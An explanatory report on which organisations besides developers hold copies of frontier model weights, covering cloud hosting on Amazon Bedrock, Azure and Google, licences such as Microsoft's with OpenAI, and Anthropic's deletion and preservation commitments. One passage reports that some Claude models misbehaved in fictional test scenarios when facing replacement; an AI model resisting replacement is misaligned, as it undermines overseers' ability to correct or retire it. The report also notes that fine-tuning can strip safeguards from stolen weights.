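# Who besides the developer holds copies of frontier AI model weights, and whether the developer can have them deleted

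## What does it mean to hold a copy of a model's weights?

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind behind Claude and ChatGPT, has billions of them, and anyone who has the weights and software to run them has the model. The weights are the product of everything the developer spent on data, computing time and engineering. The developer stores them in files and rarely has the only copy. Cloud companies run copies for their own customers, investors and licensees have long-term rights to use them, and governments run them on classified networks. In this report, a holder is any organisation other than the developer whose machines store a copy. What holders may do with their copies, and whether the developer can have those copies deleted, matters most for frontier models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American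 research organisation RAND, defines these as models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time.

To run a language model, a computer turns the user's text into lists of numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and starts again. This process, called inference, reads the weights but does not change them, so a copy stays identical no matter how many questions it has answered.

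Weights are digital data, so they can be copied without loss, and a file forgotten on a spare disk works as well as the one in daily use. An engineer can check that two copies match by computing a short fingerprint, or hash, of each file and comparing the results. Unlike someone who returns a leased machine, a customer who returns a file of weights may still have another copy. A holder can easily prove that it has a copy by running the model for anyone who asks, but no similar test can prove that it has none.

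A file of weights does nothing without inference code, the software that carries out the multiplications in the right order, and accelerators, chips built to do many of them at once. RAND says that someone who has the weights needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), which a skilled person might infer from the structure of the weights. Both cost far less than training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Those models are now old and prices have changed, but a copy is still valuable because the developer has borne nearly all the expense before the holder receives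 it.

The files are large, but their size is hardly an obstacle to a transfer the developer has agreed to. An illustrative model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. At 8 bits per byte, that is 8 × 10¹² bits, which a network link carrying 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) a second moves in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Real transfers run somewhat slower than the link's nominal speed. At two bytes per weight, another common format, the file size and transfer time both double. RAND also puts frontier models in the range of terabytes and says their size helps defenders, since a terabyte leaving by an unapproved route is easier to notice than the architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

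### Why one deployment makes many copies

A public model needs more than one machine to answer users on several continents quickly and at all hours. To continue the illustration, if an accelerator has 200 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone fill five of them, so an operator might spread one copy across a server with eight to leave room for working data. A hundred such servers in each of ten regions would hold a thousand loaded copies. Each region also keeps the files on disk for starting new servers, and the backup system copies those disks. The developer also uses copies internally. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* lists five settings in which RAND found that weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, public service through a programming interface, and installation on a customer's premises.

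The number of copies of Claude is not public. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) inferred that a large number of Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres hold the weights, because Amazon and Google offer the model in many cloud regions and Microsoft has added it to its cloud. However, a cloud company can pass a request from one region to another, so the number of regions is only a rough guide to the number of places with a copy.

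Some copies differ from the original weights. Engineers compress weights by rounding them to fewer digits, which changes most of the numbers but often barely changes how the model behaves. Customers also fine-tune models, which means training them a little further on the customer's own data. A search for files whose fingerprint matches the original's would miss both kinds of copy, so anyone who drafts a duty to delete "the model" has to decide whether it covers these altered versions.

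Security specialists treat the number of copies as a weakness, because a single copy that is less secure can undo the protection of the others. RAND describes five levels of protection, and the second already includes gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on it. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes, among its measures for unreleased models, a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the model's weights. A developer without such a registry could not ask for every copy back, because it would not know who held them all.

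### Custody, the right to use, and the ability to erase

Who "has" a model can mean three separate things: who has custody of a copy, who has the right to use it, and who can erase it. Custody is physical and administrative control of the machines that store the copy. The right to use the copy comes from a contract or some other legal source. The ability to erase it depends on who can, in practice, reach every place where the file is stored and delete it.

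Suppose a bank licenses a model for three years, and a cloud company runs it for the bank on its own servers, in accounts the developer cannot enter. The cloud company has custody of the weights. The bank has the right to use the model but has never stored the weights on its own machines. The cloud company's engineers can erase the copy, while neither the bank nor the developer can. When the licence expires, the bank loses its right to use the model, but the file stays on the cloud company's servers. The developer may by then be fully entitled to have the file erased, but it still has to ask the cloud company to do it. If the cloud company also sends its backups to an archiving firm, its engineers cannot erase every copy themselves.

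Custody of a copy can be split between two parties. When a developer runs its model on rented hardware, the hardware's owner has the building and the machines, and the developer has the passwords. The developer can delete that copy remotely but cannot stop the owner's staff from physically reaching the server.

Anthropic and Habryka have disagreed about whether cloud companies' staff count as insiders. Anthropic's security policy at the time excluded "sophisticated insiders", people with access to the systems that process the weights, from the attackers it promised to withstand. Habryka argued that the staff and executives of cloud companies could not be insiders at Anthropic, so the promise covered them. An Anthropic employee replied that the exclusion did apply to people with authorised access at a partner, and doubted that thousands of them had authorised access to the weights. Habryka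 answered that authorisation doesn't matter, because a data-centre executive can get to the machines without it. That seems right as a description of custody, however "insider" is defined. Habryka did not think theft was likely, and this kind of access does not make it so. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, added that the company applies the same protections in cloud environments as elsewhere, and declined to discuss particular partnerships.

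Several kinds of organisation are in these positions. Data-centre landlords rent out the machines on which a developer runs its own model. Cloud companies run a developer's model themselves and sell access to it. Investors and licensees have contractual rights, which may or may not include a copy of the weights. Governments keep copies on classified networks, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Some customers run a model on their own premises, sometimes on air-gapped machines, which are cut off from the internet so that nobody outside can reach them.

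Developers do not choose everyone who holds a copy of their weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. When a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, RAND sees no further value in guarding particular copies, and trying to recall them would be equally pointless.

A developer can choose to give copies to very few others. In an October 2023 post quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it distributed the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models to nobody outside the company except Microsoft. That statement is three years old and covers only who received copies from OpenAI.

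### Why a developer might want copies gone

A developer might want a copy of its model's weights deleted because a partnership has ended, a customer has stopped paying, or a competitor has bought the company that holds the copy. A court or regulator might also order a product off the market.

Holding the weights matters for safety because much of what keeps a model from helping with dangerous requests is separate from them, including software that screens questions and answers and staff who watch for abuse. A developer that runs its own service controls these safeguards, but someone else with the weights can run the model without them. RAND considers unrestricted, unmonitored use "eminently feasible" for an attacker who has obtained the weights. Training the model to refuse does not solve this problem. In May 2025, in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework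 for catastrophic risks, Anthropic acknowledged that fine-tuning can probably remove such safeguards easily. The company thought that once others had a model's weights, the model might be unable to pass its misuse tests at all.

A copy can also become more dangerous after it leaves the developer, because better prompting, further training and new tools get more capability out of the same weights. In that version of the policy, Anthropic included a margin in its safety tests in case someone stole a model, or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, in the following months. A copy that seemed harmless when a partner received it may therefore seem dangerous two years later. The developer can retire the model from its own service by then, but doing so doesn't delete the partner's copy.

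### Anthropic's promises to delete and to preserve

In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to delete its own weights in some circumstances. The promise covered models that needed the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, a package of protections against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place at once, it would first use stopgaps, such as moving the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network. If the stopgaps also failed, Anthropic would withdraw a model it could not protect from misuse and offer a weaker one. For a model it could not protect from theft, the commitment was "we will delete model weights". The difference makes sense because a thief can take the weights even when no one is using the model. Anthropic expected to need such measures rarely.

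Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, no longer contains this promise or any other commitment to delete weights. Anthropic probably removed the promise in February 2026 with version 3.0. On its page of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) calls that version a comprehensive rewrite, and the changes it logged for versions 3.1 to 3.4 concern other matters.

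*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, does not mention deletion, but it suggests why the new policy leaves it out. The old policy tied fixed safeguards to levels of capability and implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not meet them. The new one keeps Anthropic's existing ASL-3 protections, drops the pause, and makes stronger security a recommendation to the whole industry, on the ground that a company that holds back alone just falls behind. Deleting a model is a more extreme step than pausing, so it would be odd to keep a duty to delete without a duty to pause. The old promise was also weaker than it looked because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

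In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons. Some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when facing replacement, and Anthropic hoped that making retirement less final would reduce the motive to do so. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Most speculatively, the models might have interests that matter morally. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process.

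From November 2025 to February 2026, both promises were in force, and on paper they could conflict. If Anthropic could not secure a released model, one promise required it to delete the weights and the other required it to keep them. In practice, keeping a single copy on a disconnected disk in a vault might have satisfied both. Preservation takes only one copy, so it gives Anthropic no reason to want a partner to keep its copy, and a developer can consistently save its own copy while wanting all others deleted.

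Neither promise extends to copies that partners hold. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to document how a model would meet the ASL-3 criteria in "a third-party partner's environment", but it did not connect that requirement to deletion or explain how Anthropic would delete weights on machines it did not run. The nearest provision in version 3.4 is that a designated officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The preservation commitment does not mention partners either. This omission matters because, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted at the time in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commitment lasts only as long as the company. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it fails. A partner with a copy would be an obvious candidate, but Anthropic has not committed to any such arrangement.

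## Which cloud companies hold copies, and can the developer reach them?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to models that other companies developed. Whether the developer can delete a copy depends on who runs the machines behind the model, which a cloud catalogue listing does not show. In partner-operated hosting, the developer hands over the weights and the cloud company runs the model in accounts the developer cannot enter. In developer-operated hosting, the developer rents hardware from the cloud company and runs the model itself.

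Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Claude in two ways. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a newer product, in which Anthropic runs the model and AWS handles logins and billing.

### How a model gets onto Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock is an AWS service that lets customers send text to a model and get an answer without managing servers. AWS says it offers more than 100 models, from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek.

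According to AWS's customer guide *Generative AI data protection with Amazon Bedrock*, developers can only write their model into a storage bucket (an online folder) and cannot see customers' prompts or personalised models. AWS then copies the model into one of its own accounts. An AWS account is a closed set of servers, storage and permissions that outsiders can't use unless its owner lets them. Bedrock has a dedicated deployment account for each developer, and developers can't access these accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Poolside, a developer of coding models, describes the same arrangement: its models are stored encrypted in a Bedrock deployment account.

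AWS Community's *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* (2024), a summary of a talk at an AWS security conference, describes how Bedrock handles a request. Bedrock's public interface passes the request to the software that runs the model. That software fetches the base model from storage in a separate, dedicated account. The Bedrock service team owns and operates the account in which the model runs. A customer with very heavy use can also reserve capacity, in which case AWS loads the model onto machines that serve no other customer.

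AWS's *Amazon Bedrock User Guide* (2024) described delivery a little differently. Each developer uploaded its models to its own "escrow account", and Bedrock's account had permission to call them there. If Bedrock depended on the file in the escrow account, a developer who could delete that file might have been able to stop the service, but AWS did not say whether developers could delete it. The conference summary from the same year already describes the model as running in an account that AWS owns, so AWS may have changed only its wording and not the design. Under the current description, deleting or replacing the delivered file would not remove the copies in the deployment account.

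Anthropic says in *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* that its personnel have no access to the machines that run Claude there, which it calls "zero operator access". In *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, which describes the software that runs models on Bedrock, AWS uses the same phrase to mean that its own staff have no technical means of reaching customers' data. That promise covers prompts and answers. It does not stop AWS from administering the service, which includes installing models and taking them down, so AWS engineers may still be able to order a model's removal.

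The same Anthropic page helps locate the copies more accurately than a count of cloud regions, which is roughly what Habryka had to rely on. It lists 27 AWS regions where customers can call Claude through one of Bedrock's two interfaces. In most of them, AWS may send the request to another region for processing. In seven (Tokyo, Melbourne, Stockholm, Ireland, Northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon), customers can have the request processed in that region alone, so each of the seven must be able to load at least one Claude model. Some of the other 20 may hold no weights. The list does not show which models each region can load, so it does not establish a minimum number of regions holding any particular version of Claude.

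### Copies that customers have altered

Bedrock also lets customers fine-tune some models, which creates copies that the developer never delivered. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs* explains that AWS makes a separate, private copy of the base model and trains it on the customer's data. AWS keeps the fine-tuned model in the region where the customer requested it, and the customer uses it through Bedrock without downloading it.

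The customer has some power over such a copy that the developer lacks. AWS encrypts the copy with a key it owns by default, but the customer can supply a key instead. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, customers can remove the service's access to their key at any time. Bedrock then cannot decrypt the stored file, and neither can anyone else without the key. The customer can also delete the custom model. If the developer wanted every descendant of a model deleted, it would have to get AWS to find these private copies too, including some belonging to customers who had paid to train them and had done nothing wrong.

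### What power the developer keeps on Bedrock

Anthropic has some control over how customers use Claude on Bedrock. Customers start with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute, and Anthropic says they can request up to 5 million without its approval, which implies that it has a say in larger requests. Only customers who pass a verification can use its most restricted models, which are in the Mythos line. These controls limit who can use the models and how much, but they don't give Anthropic a way to reach the weights on Bedrock.

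AWS monitors for misuse itself, but developers also influence how it does so. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days for automated checks, and its staff may review whatever the checks flag. Some customers are exempt until the end of 2026. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days. It does not pass any of this material to the developers. AWS's *Data retention* adds that some developers require AWS to conduct human review as a condition of offering their models.

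This is a recent change. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* described a setting under which AWS shared customers' data with developers that required it, and customers had to accept the setting to use certain models. AWS now calls that setting "legacy". A developer that used to see suspicious traffic would now have to rely on AWS to notice a dangerous customer and suspend that customer's access, so the developer might never see evidence that would give it good reason to want a copy withdrawn.

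AWS presents shutting the developer out as a benefit to customers, and many of them choose Bedrock for that reason. A bank or hospital can send Claude confidential text knowing that Anthropic's staff cannot read it. AWS could in principle keep prompts private and still let a developer delete its own model, because AWS's permission system treats reading, writing and deleting as separate actions. But a mistaken or malicious delete command from the developer would cut off thousands of AWS customers at once, so a cloud company that sells dependable service has good reason not to allow it.

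### When Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's hardware

On Claude Platform on AWS, customers log in and pay through AWS, but Anthropic manages the machines that handle their requests. Anthropic is the data processor, the company legally responsible for handling prompts and answers on the customer's behalf. It also sets the usage limits, and new models typically appear on the platform the same day as on Anthropic's own service. On Bedrock, AWS is the data processor and sets the release schedule.

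Until recently, the copy was not necessarily in an Amazon building, despite the product's name. Anthropic may run the model outside AWS for workspaces (the units into which customers divide their use) created before 18 September 2026, but it uses AWS infrastructure for later ones.

The two products run on separate pools of computing capacity, one operated by Anthropic and the other by AWS. Claude Fable 5.2 is available on both, so Amazon's data centres almost certainly contain at least one copy that Anthropic can delete by itself and another that it can't. The files may be identical and may be in the same buildings, but one is in Anthropic's account and the other is in AWS's.

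Customers can also run their work on both products and switch between them if one fails. That is sensible planning for an outage, but it also limits what Anthropic could achieve by shutting down only the copies it operates, since a customer with access to both could move its work to Bedrock within minutes. Anthropic itself recommends Bedrock to organisations that need certain US government security approvals or want AWS to be the only company processing their data. The customers whose use is most sensitive therefore tend to end up on the copies that Anthropic cannot reach. (Classified cloud regions are a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

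### OpenAI's models, Google Cloud and Microsoft

OpenAI's October 2023 statement that only Microsoft received its weights is out of date. AWS has announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is generally available on Bedrock, and *Security*, a page in the documentation for one of AWS's application-building tools, states that AWS owns and manages the infrastructure that hosts every model on Bedrock. AWS says that developers cannot access the deployment accounts, so OpenAI is presumably in the same position there as Anthropic.

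AWS also has a closer product partnership with OpenAI. Its Managed Agents service, still in preview, combines OpenAI's models with OpenAI's "harness", the software that lets a model plan, call tools and keep working until a task is done. AWS says all inference for this service runs on Bedrock. AWS can therefore hold the model's weights even when a product carries OpenAI's name and uses OpenAI's software.

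Microsoft has sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud since before Bedrock opened. It hosts them in its own environment and runs the service separately from ChatGPT and OpenAI's own API, so this too is partner-operated hosting. OpenAI has also long run its own products on Azure hardware. As with Claude at Amazon, the same company's data centres can therefore contain both copies that the developer operates and copies that the cloud company operates. Microsoft also differs from AWS in having a long-term licence to OpenAI's technology, which the next section covers.

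Claude became available in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's model catalogue, in November 2025 under a different arrangement from OpenAI's. At launch, Anthropic ran the models on infrastructure it managed, and Microsoft provided access and billing, much as AWS does for Claude Platform on AWS. The companies may have added other forms of hosting since, but the launch arrangement shows that a cloud company can list a model without being given a copy. Habryka treated Claude's arrival in Microsoft's cloud as a sign that Microsoft data centres held the weights. They might have, if Anthropic was renting servers there, but the listing alone was weak evidence.

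Google Cloud sells Claude as a fully managed service, which suggests that Google operates it. But "managed" mainly means that customers do not have to run servers, and it does not establish whether Anthropic's engineers can enter the accounts that hold the weights. Amazon states explicitly that developers are locked out, but that does not show that Google locks them out too. Anthropic also rents large amounts of Google's specialised AI chips for its own work, so Google's data centres probably contain copies that Anthropic operates, regardless of who can access those in the managed service.

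### When the cloud company is only a landlord

Some companies mainly rent out computing power. OpenAI, for instance, has large contracts with CoreWeave, which specialises in AI data centres, and with Oracle, a software and cloud company. In this kind of deal, the provider supplies buildings, electricity, cooling and accelerator servers, and the developer installs its own software and weights. The provider doesn't need to sell access to the model or know which version is running.

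To remove a copy, the developer's engineers first stop the programs that are serving the model, which frees the accelerators' memory. They then delete the files from the disks attached to each server, from shared storage and from any backups. Ordinary deletion often only marks disk space as free and leaves the data there until something overwrites it. If the developer encrypted the files, it can destroy the key to make any remaining data unreadable. This works best when the developer alone holds the key. If the cloud company's system manages the keys, the developer depends on the company to destroy every copy of them.

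The cloud company's staff can still cut the power or remove a disk, and depending on how the service is set up, they may also be able to copy a storage volume. Encryption protects the weights on a removed disk. It gives less protection while the model is running, because an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights to use them. Special hardware can improve protection during use, as a later section explains.

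The developer can erase its weights from rented servers, but the cloud company could still have a copy if it had made one of its own. The company has little reason to do so, and the theft would put its whole business at risk. A dispute is the more practical danger. If the developer stops paying, the cloud company can lock it out of the machines, and the developer can no longer delete the files. The developer can protect itself by encrypting everything in advance and keeping the keys elsewhere.

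Developer-operated hosting also makes copies easier to track. The developer's own software controls which servers load the weights, so it can log each transfer. On Bedrock, AWS decides how many servers load the weights and in which regions, so the developer would need an inventory from AWS to check whether a deletion was complete.

### Do partners' copies stay in service after retirement?

When a developer retires a model from its own service, its partners may keep offering it. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* states that partners set the retirement dates on the platforms they operate, and that these dates can differ from Anthropic's own.

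Anthropic, for example, retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its own service in late October 2025, but the model was due to stay on Amazon's Bedrock for another four or five months, until March 2026, according to Educative's *The final countdown for Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025), a newsletter that quotes AWS's release notes. In slides posted on 29 October 2025, a speaker using the name quiver (2025) noted that AWS had not yet announced an end date for the model in its Tokyo region. Google also publishes dates for its own platform, so a customer can't learn from either Anthropic's or Amazon's retirement notice when the last copy will go out of service.

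AWS has commercial reasons not to follow the developer's schedule, since customers build products on a model and need time to test a replacement. In *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS promises to keep a model on Bedrock for at least 12 months before its end of life. For models launched since then, *Model lifecycle* replaces this rule with terms for each model, which can include an earliest end-of-life date. A developer that wanted its model off Bedrock early would be asking AWS to go back on what it had told its customers. AWS might agree in an emergency, and its contracts with developers may provide for one, but its public schedule is designed to keep models available.

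End of life on Bedrock also doesn't necessarily mean that AWS has deleted a model's weights. AWS defines it to mean that, on or soon after the date, the model is no longer available in any region and requests to it fail. The slides by quiver show a request to Claude 2.1 that returned the error "This model version has reached the end of its life". AWS could return that message whether it had erased the weights or only stopped loading them.

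AWS says requests to a retired model will fail after its end-of-life date "unless there is a private arrangement between you and the provider for continued access". This exception suggests that AWS does not always erase a model on the day it retires it, because somebody must still have a working copy to honour such an arrangement. AWS could in theory delete the weights and ask the developer to deliver them again, but keeping the old file would be simpler. The arrangement is between the customer and the developer, so the developer could presumably decline to make one. That would end the customer's use of the model, but the file might still be in AWS's storage.

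AWS's definition of end of life thus contains no promise to erase anything. Retirement notices from Google and Microsoft are also mainly about when customers will lose access, and a company can end access without deleting any files. All three companies have little financial reason to delete old models. Keeping the one-terabyte model from the earlier illustration in ordinary cloud storage costs a few tens of dollars a month, far less than running it, so a cloud company saves nearly all the expense of an old model by taking it off the accelerators. Security is a better reason to delete. A developer that wants the weights deleted would need to have agreed on that with the cloud company, and a later section covers the contract terms that might require it.

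The table shows each company's position in these arrangements. "Erase" here means deleting the files through the system's own controls. Whoever owns the hardware can also destroy the disks.

| Host | Who operates the model | Who can log in | Who can erase the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock: Claude and OpenAI's models | AWS | AWS; the developer cannot | AWS |
| Amazon Bedrock: a customer's fine-tuned copy | AWS | AWS; the customer can use the copy but not enter the account | AWS or the customer |
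| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud: Claude | Apparently Google | Google; Anthropic's access is unclear | Google; Anthropic's ability is unclear |
| Microsoft Azure: OpenAI's models | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Microsoft Foundry: Claude, as launched in November 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Rented servers, such as CoreWeave's or Oracle's | The developer | The developer, unless the landlord locks it out | The developer, while it can log in or if it alone holds the encryption keys |

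## What do investors and licensees have a right to keep?

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, owns part of OpenAI, and has a licence to its technology through 2032. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Apple has a deal with Google to build its own models on Gemini. Any of these companies might have a right to keep using a model that its developer wants to withdraw.

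Buying shares in a developer doesn't by itself give an investor a right to the weights. Shareholders have a claim on the company's profits and sometimes a vote, but the company still owns its property. According to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. There is no public sign that this money bought any of them a copy of a model. To get one, an investor would need a licence, which is permission to use someone else's intellectual property (IP) in ways the owner could otherwise forbid, such as copying a model or building it into a product.

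### How Microsoft's licence has changed

The CMA was investigating whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger, and it had access to the contracts. The companies signed their first agreement in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. They replaced it in 2021 and again in January 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. The 2023 agreement, due to end in 2030, gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to OpenAI's IP. OpenAI kept identical rights, so "exclusive" presumably meant that no third company could have a similar licence.

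In January 2025, Microsoft said its licence gave it rights to OpenAI's IP, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for the length of the contract, through 2030, for use in products such as its assistant, Copilot. The CMA adds that either company could commercialise the IP independently, subject to restrictions omitted from its published decision.

The licence did not cover IP related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI has defined as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was said to be worried about a premature declaration. The definition was also open to argument. Software developer Willison's history of the clause quotes a report on documents that tied AGI to profits of about $100 billion. The clause gave OpenAI a strong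 bargaining position if it wanted to keep its most capable models from Microsoft, although declaring AGI would not necessarily have ended Microsoft's rights to older models.

OpenAI gave up much of that position on 28 October 2025, when it reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a public purpose. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published the same summary of a new agreement. Microsoft now held about 27 per cent of the company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A verified declaration would make Microsoft's rights to models and products non-exclusive but would no longer end them.

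The companies ended the exclusivity anyway six months later. In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that Microsoft's exclusive licence was unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced another amendment. Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence to IP for models and products through 2032, and OpenAI could offer all its products on any cloud.

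Microsoft kept everything it already held under this change, but OpenAI can now give similar rights to other companies, which will probably increase the number of holders. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, thought Microsoft was mostly approving what was already happening, since OpenAI had deals with AWS and Google Cloud. AWS now runs OpenAI's models on Bedrock, so OpenAI would have to approach at least two cloud companies if it wanted every copy of a recent model back.

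Microsoft's licence also seems to have restricted what OpenAI could do with its own weights. Under the October terms, OpenAI "is now able to release open weight models", which anyone can download, if the models meet certain capability criteria. The word "now" suggests that the earlier contract prevented this or required Microsoft's consent.

### Which weights the licence covers

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on different end dates for Microsoft's rights to two kinds of OpenAI IP. Its rights to models and products run through 2032. Its rights to "research IP", which the companies defined as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, end when an expert panel verifies AGI or after 2030, whichever comes first.

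The companies said that research IP includes models intended only for internal deployment or research. "Beyond that", they wrote, it does not include model architecture, model weights, inference code, fine-tuning code or IP related to data-centre hardware and software, and Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights".

Microsoft's rights to research IP end early, and the companies listed weights among the things that research IP "does not include." Microsoft therefore keeps its rights to the weights of released models for longer than its rights to OpenAI's research methods.

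The words "beyond that" make the treatment of internal models unclear. A model consists largely of its weights, so it would make little sense for Microsoft to lose its right to an internal model in 2030 but keep its right to that model's weights. The companies more likely meant that weights are not research IP unless they belong to internal models. On that reading, the October terms work as follows.

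| Type of OpenAI model | How long Microsoft's right lasts |
|---|---|
| Released before AGI | Through 2032 |
| Released after AGI | Through 2032, "with appropriate safety guardrails" |
| Intended only for internal use or research | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first |

A model can move from one row to another. If OpenAI builds a model for its own researchers and later sells it to the public, Microsoft's right to it would presumably extend to 2032. The announcements do not settle the reverse case, in which OpenAI trains a model for release, finds in testing that it is too dangerous to sell, and keeps it for internal research. Microsoft could argue that OpenAI had intended to release the model, so it was never research IP. OpenAI could reply that the model is now intended only for internal use. This matters because a developer might not want a partner to have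 a model that failed its safety tests.

If the panel verified AGI in 2028, the AGI condition would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's internal models two years early, when those models might be far ahead of anything on sale. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's released models, including any released later.

Microsoft may also build on what it receives. Its rights cover fine-tuning code, and the October terms let it pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone declares AGI, it must keep those models within computing limits, which the companies set well above what developers were then using to train leading models. The announcements do not cover what happens after 2032 to a model that Microsoft has made by further training OpenAI's weights.

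It is unclear how much of the October arrangement survived the April 2026 amendment. Neither company mentioned research IP, the expert panel or safety guardrails in April. The companies said OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Foley took to mean that the "until AGI" condition had gone. That seems right for the payments, but the companies used those words only about revenue, so the early end date for research IP may still stand. Amendments usually leave in place whatever they do not change, so the safest assumption is that the October terms for internal models still apply.

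### Does Microsoft actually have the files?

Microsoft's licence does not establish that it has copies of the weights. Microsoft itself runs the OpenAI models sold through Azure, which is separate evidence that it has those weights. The evidence for internal models is much weaker. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared unreleased weights only with Microsoft, which implies that Microsoft had received some by then. The statement does not show which ones, or whether OpenAI has continued to share them.

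One clause in the 2023 agreement might answer the question. The CMA records that OpenAI had to disclose certain things to Microsoft, but the published decision omits what they were. If OpenAI had to deliver the weights of each new model automatically, Microsoft probably has a large archive. If OpenAI only had to deliver them on request, Microsoft may have taken only what it needed for its products. According to techyes.pages.dev's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the full 2019 contract became public as a trial exhibit, but the companies have since replaced it several times.

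Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has made the broadest public claim about the company's position. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, computing power and data to carry on the partnership's work alone. This implies that Microsoft could already run OpenAI's models without OpenAI's help, which would require a copy of the weights. But Nadella did not mention weights, and Microsoft had good reason to reassure its customers at the time.

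Nadella's remark also shows why a partner wants a long licence. Microsoft had built products on OpenAI's models and needed to know that they would keep working if OpenAI collapsed or changed its leadership. A licence that protects a partner from losing its developer will also tend to protect it from a developer that changes its mind. (A later section takes up what happens to a licence when one of the companies goes bankrupt.)

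### What regulators learned about Amazon, Google and Microsoft

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A year later, FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, publicly reported investments totaled $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google.

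The staff found that more than one of the partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, in which they included the models, training methods and source code. In some cases the cloud company also had rights to test or commercialise it. The staff listed generative AI models first among the things the partners shared and referred to "explicit model sharing agreements". This is the best official evidence that cloud companies' rights have gone beyond reselling a model to customers. But "sharing" could mean delivering the weights or only giving engineers an account to use the model, and the staff did not distinguish between the two.

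They also found forms of access that deleting the weights would not undo. At least one cloud company had the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and one of the companies called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Another document described a risk that cloud companies would end up "cloning" their partners' research. A cloud company that has trained its own model on a partner's outputs keeps part of the value of the partner's weights even after deleting every copy.

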